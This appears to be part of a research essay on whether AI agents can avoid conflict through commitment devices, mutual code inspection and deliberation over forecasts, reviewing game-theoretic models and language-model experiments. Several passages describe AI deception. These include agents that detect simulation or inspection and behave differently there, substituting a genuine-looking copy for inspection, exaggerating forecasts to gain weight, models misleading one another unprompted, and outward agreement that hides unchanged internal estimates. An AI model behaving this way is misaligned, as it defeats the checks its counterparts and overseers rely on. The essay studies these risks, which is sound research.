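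Private information can remain a problem even when an agent is able to prove it. Clifton imagines an agent that knows both its military strength and the details of a secret technology. Unravelling would work as usual if the agent could prove its strength without exposing the technology. But if the proof would expose both, the agent might prefer to reveal neither.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds a similar secret to Slantchev and Tarar's single-offer model. B has a weak point in one of two places, and A can launch a sneak attack on either place whether or not there is a war. A would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it does not attack if it has to guess. Inspectors who assess B's army would also discover the weak point.

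Suppose a successful sneak attack would reduce B's payoff by 0.15. A strong B that let the inspectors in would get only 0.35 after the attack, even if A gave it half the prize. If B stays silent, rejects A's low offer and fights, it gets 0.4, so it prefers war to disclosure. Unlike the secret attack routes discussed earlier, the weak point doesn't affect who would win the war, so A doesn't need to know about it to make a reasonable offer.

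### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

B could safely admit the inspectors if A had already bound itself not to exploit what they found. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each side submits a device, which is a binding rule for what it will disclose and do, depending on the other side's device. For B's weak point, it could work like this:

1. Both sides aim for the same settlement, in which B's share equals its true chance of winning and A leaves the weak point alone.
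2. Each submits a device, and each device checks the other.
3. If both devices are the expected ones, B reveals its strength and its weak point, and both sides carry out the settlement.
4. If A has submitted a different device, B reveals nothing and fights.

A has no reason to submit a different device, because war would leave it 0.1 worse off than the settlement whether B is strong or weak.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can produce any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each type of each side expects at least what it could get if the others punished it for deviating. In the two-type example, one such outcome is peace for every pair of types, with the prize divided according to the true odds.

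Forges had proved a similar result in 2013 for agents that could make conditional commitments but could not prove their types. In that setting, the outcome also had to give no type a reason to pose as another. The same requirement forced two strong sides to fight under the reporting rule. It no longer applies when the devices disclose true types.

A program that cooperates only with one exact counterpart is fragile, because it would punish a harmless program that differed by a single line. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore give a version in which each program simulates the other to predict its action. Two programs that kept simulating each other might never finish, so at each level of simulation they cooperate without checking with a small probability ε. The programs share the random numbers that determine this, but they have no access to their own level of simulation, because a program that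 could detect it was being simulated could cooperate there and cheat in the real interaction.

Cooperating without checking gives a cheat a small opportunity. The most a cheat can gain is (1 − ε)^(−2) − 1 times the largest payoff in the game. The proof that the simulations end relies on random numbers below ε coming up at two levels in a row, which takes an average of (1 + ε)/ε² levels. If the largest payoff is 1, this gives:

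| ε | Most a cheat can gain | Average levels until two draws in a row are below ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 10,100 |

A smaller ε leaves less to gain by cheating but requires deeper simulations. The number of program calls can grow exponentially with depth, so practical agents would need a way to avoid repeating calculations.

The model assumes a common prior, a trustworthy source of shared random numbers, and agreement on which settlement to aim for. It also assumes that each side can read or run the code that actually controls the other. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealized standard, and say that neither human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and ability to commit that it requires.

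### Whether the inspected agent is the real one

An agent that shares its source code still has to show that this code governs its behavior. Sharing the code might also reveal the agent's private information before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information separate from the code that determines strategy. Alternatively, copies of both agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only permitted information. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

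This would protect the secrets but not prove the copies were genuine. A could put a peaceful copy in the box and use a different agent to command its forces. Giving B access to the machine that runs A's agent would make a simple substitution harder, but A might have other machines, including some it plans to switch on only after the talks. Even a genuine copy might behave differently if it worked out that it was in a box. Hiding the level of simulation does not help if the copy has other clues.

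Inspecting an agent also reveals little about an army if the agent knows only what its government has told it. Suppose A has a weak army but gives its agent false reports of a strong one. The agent would honestly put A's chance of winning at 0.65, and a perfect inspection would confirm that it was honest. DiGiovanni and Clifton's model avoids this problem by assuming that disclosed types are true. In practice, B would still need to check the reports, perhaps with satellites or by sending inspectors to military bases.

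Clifton gives other reasons why capable agents might not disclose enough to avoid war. Designing a more transparent successor could take so long that the agent falls dangerously behind its rivals. AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves or examine one another. An agent's willingness to fight might also depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of resources. If the simulations took more resources than the war would, they would not be worth running just to avoid it.

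Partial progress could even make conflict worse because, as Clifton notes, agents whose commitments are more credible may make more threats. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of ransomware, which works better if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

### What AI systems can check so far

Hammond and colleagues expect that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures, because these failures come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability. They also report that mutual transparency between agents "has yet to find practical applications", though some later work tests parts of the idea.

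Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They used 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced the programs' descriptive names, and 84.2% when they scrambled all the names in the code. The models were less accurate on programs that made random choices.

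In the two-type example, reports that are right two-thirds of the time are enough to reopen the settlement range between two strong sides. The 84% figure is higher than that, but it comes from programs in a public library, and a rival would choose code that an inspector was likely to misread. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 read each other's previous programs and then write new ones to play against each other. Agents told to use deception tried feints and other tricks, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. All of these programs were short and readable, whereas a language model's decisions depend on billions of numerical weights, which are much harder to interpret.

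Language models can also interpret an opponent's code without formally proving what it will do, as in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). This makes the code easier to use in practice, but the interpretation may be wrong.

If inspection takes a lot of resources, agents might check only some claims. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models negotiations in which agents give structured reasons and can carry out only a limited number of audits. The two-type example shows how often audits might be needed to keep agents honest. A weak side gets 0.35 on average if it tells the truth and 0.65 if it successfully claims to be strong. If an audit exposes the lie and war follows, it gets 0.25. The chance of an audit must therefore be at least three in four to remove the incentive to lie. The threat of war must also be binding, because both sides would rather settle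 once the audit has exposed the lie.

Other researchers have worked on commitments that do not depend on understanding the agent. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), an agent works inside a software enclosure called the Airlock. Before each action, such as making a payment or sending a document, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects an agreed contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if it fails. Both parties can use remote attestation, a way to check the software on a distant computer, to verify what software the Airlock is running.

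In Ciliberto and colleagues' main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip and a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and lets the agent send it only to the consulate, without seeing what it contains. If a fraudulent email leads the agent to try to send the passport elsewhere, the Airlock blocks the attempt. It does not need to detect the fraud or understand the agent's motives. They prove that the contract's constraints hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the Airlock works as designed and its descriptions of the available tools are accurate.

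A similar system might let A's agent examine a confidential file on B's army and report only the army's strength. B could then prove its strength without exposing its weak point, though someone would still have to check that the file was accurate. A promise not to go to war is much harder to enforce this way. Ciliberto and colleagues develop their system for one agent under one contract, and the Airlock can block only actions that have to pass through it. It can hold a passport or a deposit, but a government could still order an attack through its ordinary chain of command.

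## What happens when language models exchange forecasts

Rivals may be unwilling or unable to show each other their code and files, which would leave their AI agents with little to exchange except forecasts and the reasons behind them. In deliberation, language models see one another's forecasts or reasons and then revise their own. Researchers have tested this mostly on cooperative tasks and usually report whether the answers became more accurate. To judge whether deliberation could prevent a war, we also need to know whether the estimates moved closer together, and why.

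When two strong sides in the two-type example learn from each other's estimates of A's chance, they move from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.5, so their estimates become more accurate as well as closer to each other. If B instead adopts A's 0.65 without new evidence, which is called herding, the estimates agree but B's is as far from 0.5 as before. A might also persuade B by arguing more skilfully, which can move B's estimate towards the truth or away from it.

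If the two sides agreed on 0.65, there would still be a settlement range. But if they divided the prize in that proportion, B would get 0.35, less than the 0.4 it could expect from war, so the peace might last only until B noticed its mistake.

### How close the estimates come

Language models readily agree when asked to. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, put three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) in a simulated chat room. Each model first answered alone, and the others saw its answer only if it mentioned that answer in the chat. The researchers told the models to try to reach consensus within ten rounds, using messages of about seven words. A group counted as agreeing only if all three models gave exactly the same answer.

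| Task | Groups that agreed exactly |
|---|---|
| Estimating the number of disks in a jar from a photograph | 167 of 168 |
| Rating papers submitted to an AI conference from 1 to 10 | 600 of 600 |
| Forecasting the 2026 football World Cup | 175 of 176 |

The instruction to seek consensus may explain much of this. In the first two tasks, the researchers later asked each model privately for a new answer and said it could return to its original one. For 82 of the 100 papers, the private ratings matched the agreed rating exactly. The models mostly kept to the agreement when they no longer had to, although the whole conversation was still in their context.

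Models also converge without being asked to agree. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.4-mini forecast 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. Their method, InfoDelphi, gives every agent the half of the documents that best match the question and divides the rest among them as private evidence. The agents forecast alone, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

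The variance among the three forecasts fell by 73% on average, so the typical gap between them roughly halved. When every agent had all the documents, the variance fell by about 90%, and the typical gap shrank by about 70%. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to private evidence. But the variance also fell by about 90% when they chose the shared and private documents at random, so private evidence alone cannot explain the difference.

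If the gap of 0.30 between two strong sides shrank by half, to 0.15, it would be smaller than the total cost of war, 0.20, and a settlement range would reappear. If the total cost were only 0.02, the gap would still be far too large for a settlement.

Dhayalkar (2026) measured these movements one exchange at a time in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*. He gave eight small open models a starting probability for a factual claim, showed them another agent's probability, and calculated their revised estimates from the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer. Over 73,080 exchanges, some revised estimates moved away from the other agent's figure and others went past it, so the models were not simply averaging the two.

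Such movements break the standard mathematical models of consensus, as Dhayalkar argues, but they can be rational. Suppose an event starts at even odds, A's evidence supports a probability of 0.7, and B's independent evidence supports 0.6. Multiplying the odds, as in the missile dispute, gives a combined probability of about 0.78. A should raise its forecast after hearing B's lower one, because B's evidence also favors the event.

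More worryingly, groups can become confident in false claims. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents, and this happened in the populations based on four of the eight models. Which agents talked to which made almost no difference. A small bias can have this effect if it accumulates. For example, if each exchange raised the average estimate by 0.01, a group that started at 0.30 would be close to certain after 70 exchanges. The largest of the eight models has only 9 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

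A model's stated agreement may also go further than any change inside it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) similarly finds that internal signs of agreement lag behind what models express in conversation. An agent in this state might go back to its old forecast when it had to decide whether to fight. (Whether a model's outputs count as beliefs at all is the separate question that Konigsberg raised.)

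### Whether the forecasts improve

In the most direct test on real forecasts, deliberation helped slightly, and only in groups of different models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, covering geopolitics, economics, technology and science. Each group contained either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or three copies of one of them. The three models either received the same background information or had it divided among them. Each model forecast alone, read the other two forecasts with their reasoning, and could then revise its own. The prompt included the line "Do not feel obligated to update".

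Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if deliberation had no effect.

| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
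| Different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from about 0.606 to 0.618. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for running four tests. The simplest adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four results meets that threshold.

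The experiment also could not show whether models pool private evidence. The background information did not improve the forecasts that models made alone, so the models had little useful evidence to share. Schneider and Schramm do not report how far the forecasts converged, so we cannot tell whether the small gain in accuracy came with much convergence.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found clearer gains. In the disk task, a single model's estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 3.0 before discussion and 2.5 after it. The average of a group's three original estimates was wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the agreed estimate by 2.5, so discussion reduced the error more than averaging did. Discussion also improved the ratings of conference papers, judged against the conference's decisions. Groups made up of copies of one model gained nothing in either task.

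The World Cup forecasts are the most similar to forecasts of a conflict, because nobody could know the answers in advance. The models predicted the winners of 12 groups and 32 knockout matches before each round began. They had no search tools, and their training data ended by July 2025. The researchers recorded Polymarket's prices at the same time for comparison. The table gives averages calculated from their list of all 44 events.

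| Source | Probability given to the market's favorite | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Models forecasting alone | 0.63 | 0.184 |
| Groups after deliberation | 0.64 | 0.176 |
| Polymarket | 0.68 | 0.165 |

The groups did better than the independent models in 31 of the 44 events. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and the market, and moderate statistical evidence that there was none, even though the market had much more recent information. The market still had the lowest error of the three, and 44 events are too few to rule out a modest advantage for it.

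Any slight increase in the models' confidence in favorites would also have improved their scores, because the market's favorites won 35 times out of 44 (80%), more often than any of the three sources predicted. Deliberation raised the forecasts by an average of 0.011, and adding that amount to every independent forecast would have produced nearly half of the improvement.

The groups did not simply adopt their best member's opinion. Gemini on its own beat the groups in the disk task and the World Cup, and Claude on its own beat them on the conference papers. The researchers point out that nobody could have known beforehand which model would be best. If two rivals' agents differ in skill, reaching agreement might make the more skilled agent's forecast worse.

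### Why copies gain so little from debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale during debate, meaning that its expected value after the next round equals its current value. A round of debate may move the agent towards the truth or away from it, but these changes average out to zero.

In the model, an agent's belief works like an urn of colored balls. Suppose each agent has three balls for the correct answer and two for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. When it hears another agent's answer, it adds a ball of the matching color. A correct answer raises its share of correct balls to 4/6, and a wrong one lowers it to 3/6. These outcomes have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected share is still 0.6.

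If every agent hears every answer, they all add the same balls to their urns, so their beliefs converge whether or not they are right. The theorem assumes that each agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, which is a natural assumption for copies with identical inputs. Choi and colleagues also extend the result to agents with different beliefs. In that case, a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant on average.

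The urn agents learn nothing because they treat each answer as a new observation, although it came from beliefs just like their own. Honest Bayesians with private evidence do better. In the two-type example, exchanging estimates raises the average probability each side gives to the eventual outcome from 0.545 to 0.59. From a Bayesian's own point of view, its estimate is also a martingale, but new evidence still makes the estimate more accurate on average.

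To test their model of debate, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small language model debate questions from seven benchmarks. The agents saw all of one another's answers and voted at the end. The average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
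|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Most of the benefit of using five agents therefore came from counting their votes. Debate helped much more when the researchers stopped agents from abandoning correct answers, and the Qwen agents then reached 82.9% accuracy after five rounds. But this method requires someone who already knows which answers are correct. Voting would do little to help two rivals, because each could vote for its own forecast.

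Debate did sometimes beat voting. When agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. The theorem also doesn't show that copies can never learn from each other. The agents it models count answers and ignore the evidence behind them, but two copies that have read different documents can each learn from what the other has read.

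### What another agent's number can reveal

InfoDelphi gives copies different documents for this reason. Li and colleagues compared several versions of the method by average squared error:

| Version | Squared error | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Exchange of numbers only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Exchange of numbers and reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Numbers and reasons, all documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
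| Numbers and reasons, with a third round | 0.196 | 75.7% |

The paper argues that exchanging numbers alone could not have helped, because processing data cannot add information about the outcome (the data processing inequality). It describes a chain in which an agent's evidence produces its first forecast, which then produces its second. If the second forecast did depend only on the first, it could indeed contain no more information about the outcome than the first did.

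But an agent's second forecast also depends on the other agents' numbers, which depend on evidence the agent has not seen. In the two-type example, hearing a single number lowers each side's average squared error from 0.2275 to 0.205. The agents in the nine-state dialogue described earlier also reached agreement by exchanging only numbers. The inequality does rule out a group learning more than its combined evidence contains.

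In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested how much evidence a reported probability conveys. In one task, three agents each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time and the result of an inspection that all three shared. A formula combined their probabilities, counting the inspection only once. With two Qwen models, the formula gave exactly the probability that pooling all the evidence would give, in all 32 possible patterns of evidence.

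In another task, one agent knew the specifications a customer had ordered, including the type of connector, and another knew what had arrived. This resembles the secret attack routes, because neither agent could tell from its own connector type whether the two matched. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave the right answer in all 60.

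A formula combined the numbers, so these results show what information the numbers contained but not whether a language model could have extracted it. The agents in the numbers-only version of InfoDelphi apparently could not. To learn from a rival's forecast of 0.35, an agent has to know what evidence would have led the rival to that number and what evidence would have led it to a different one. The two-type example assumes that agents know this, but Li and colleagues' agents did not know which documents the others had.

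Some of the differences between versions of InfoDelphi may be due to chance. Over three runs of the full method, GPT-5.4-mini's average squared error was 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The headline figure of 0.178 therefore came from a run with lower error than average, and the method may have no real advantage over the version in which all documents were shared. Exchanging reasons instead of numbers alone gave a larger advantage, which is more likely to be real. Deliberation also lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's error from 0.184 to 0.163, but it lowered the weaker Llama 4 Scout's only from 0.209 to 0.204.

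Agents that share their reasons can pass on a decisive fact. In one case, three agents forecast whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a cryptocurrency sale. Two had read about record demand and put the chance at 0.97 and 0.93. The third had a page from the exchange running the sale, which showed commitments of about $276 million. After reading the third agent's explanation, the other two lowered their forecasts to 0.01.

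In another example from Li and colleagues, one agent's documents included a market page showing that the question had resolved "No". If other sets of documents contained similar pages, some of InfoDelphi's success came from agents passing on known answers, which they could not do before a war.

Chu and Shen found two further obstacles, even for honest agents. One is that an agent may not know which of its facts the other needs. In their lookup task, one agent held a manual and another needed a single entry from it. Messages were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). When the first agent sent as much of the manual as would fit, 74 out of 100 answers were correct. When the other agent could ask first, all 100 were correct. Rivals might be reluctant to ask, because the question would reveal which fact they considered important.

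The recipient may also fail to use what it receives. When a Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compressed code, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when allowed to reason for longer.

### Following without new evidence

A language model that changes its answer after a discussion might have changed it without the discussion. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* with five copies of GPT-4o answering multiple-choice questions. They took 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed and asked each copy to answer again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and seeing the others' answers and reasons. When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37% of their answers.

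The table shows the results of the changes. The second row includes only agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, and the third includes only those that had also kept it after seeing the others' answers without reasons.

| What led the agent to switch | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Seeing others' answers | 349 | 295 | 316 |
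| Seeing others' reasons as well | 146 | 166 | 175 |

29% of the agents that had kept their answer when reconsidering alone switched to another agent's answer after seeing it without explanation. These changes corrected slightly more errors than they introduced. Overall, individual accuracy on these questions was 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after seeing answers and reasons. But the accuracy of the group's majority vote over all 4,900 questions was 77.35% either way, and exchanging reasons used 57% more tokens.

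Schneider and Schramm did not ask their models to reconsider alone, so reconsidering might explain some of the improvement in their diverse groups. However, their groups of copies could also reconsider, and they did not improve.

Hao and colleagues also varied how many of an agent's four peers gave the correct answer:

| Peers with the correct answer | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
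| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

A single correct agent seldom persuaded the others. The agent in the cryptocurrency example persuaded two others, but it had a specific figure from a reliable source. Following the majority makes sense when its members formed their opinions independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

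People follow majorities too, but *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that language models' revisions follow their group more closely than people's do. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) finds that models conform more to a wrong consensus from their own group than to one from another group. Agents working for rivals might therefore herd less than teammates, but they might also ignore accurate forecasts from the other side for the same reason.

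InfoDelphi failed on the question of whether Israel would strike Iran by November 30, 2025. All three agents had read reports of the strikes in June 2025, and each put the probability at 0.98. After reading one another's reasons, they raised it to between 0.995 and 0.998. The market resolved "No", probably because its rules, contrary to the agents' assumption, did not count the June strikes.

The three agents agreed before the exchange, and it only made them more certain of a wrong answer. They reached 0.98 by counting reports of the same events several times. Their increased confidence would have been justified if their evidence had been independent.

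### When one agent gains by moving another's estimate

These deliberation experiments didn't reward any agent for misleading the others. Rivals would have a strong incentive to do so, and some methods that suit honest groups would make it easier. InfoDelphi, for example, gives more weight to forecasts further from 0.5. This suits honest agents, because the most extreme quarter of its forecasts were right 94.7% of the time and the least extreme quarter only 62.7%. But a rival could gain weight by reporting a more extreme forecast than it believes.

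Suppose two strong sides used this rule to agree on A's chance of winning. If A honestly said 0.65 and B said 0.35, the rule would give 0.5. If A exaggerated and said 0.9 while B still said 0.35, the rule would give about 0.83, and a simple average would give 0.625. If the agreed estimate determined A's share of the prize, A would gain about 0.33 of the prize by exaggerating.

Agents can manipulate reasons too. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the agents that switched only after seeing reasons went from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right, although nobody was trying to mislead them. Li and colleagues warn that persuasive but flawed reasons could spread errors through a group. In the bargaining experiments discussed earlier, models misled each other without being told to, so we should expect an agent in a real dispute to choose arguments that serve its own side.

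Training agents to be stubborn may not solve the problem. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention that made agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers, whether or not those answers were correct. It prevented helpful changes as well as harmful ones and did not detectably improve accuracy. An agent that ignored all of its rival's arguments would be safe from manipulation but would also miss honest evidence that the rival was strong.

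None of these experiments had rivals forecast their own conflict, with private evidence about their own forces and a reward for shifting the other's estimate. A new experiment could have two models command simulated armies, each with a private report on its own army's strength. The models would talk before they either agreed on how to divide a prize or fought, and the experimenter could calculate the true odds from the simulator. In one version, each model's reward would be its share of the prize, and in another both would earn more for accurate forecasts. Comparing the two versions would show how much of any remaining disagreement came from the incentive to mislead.

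After the talks, the experimenter should also ask each model privately for its estimate, because a public agreement would mean little if the private estimates still differed by more than the total cost of war.
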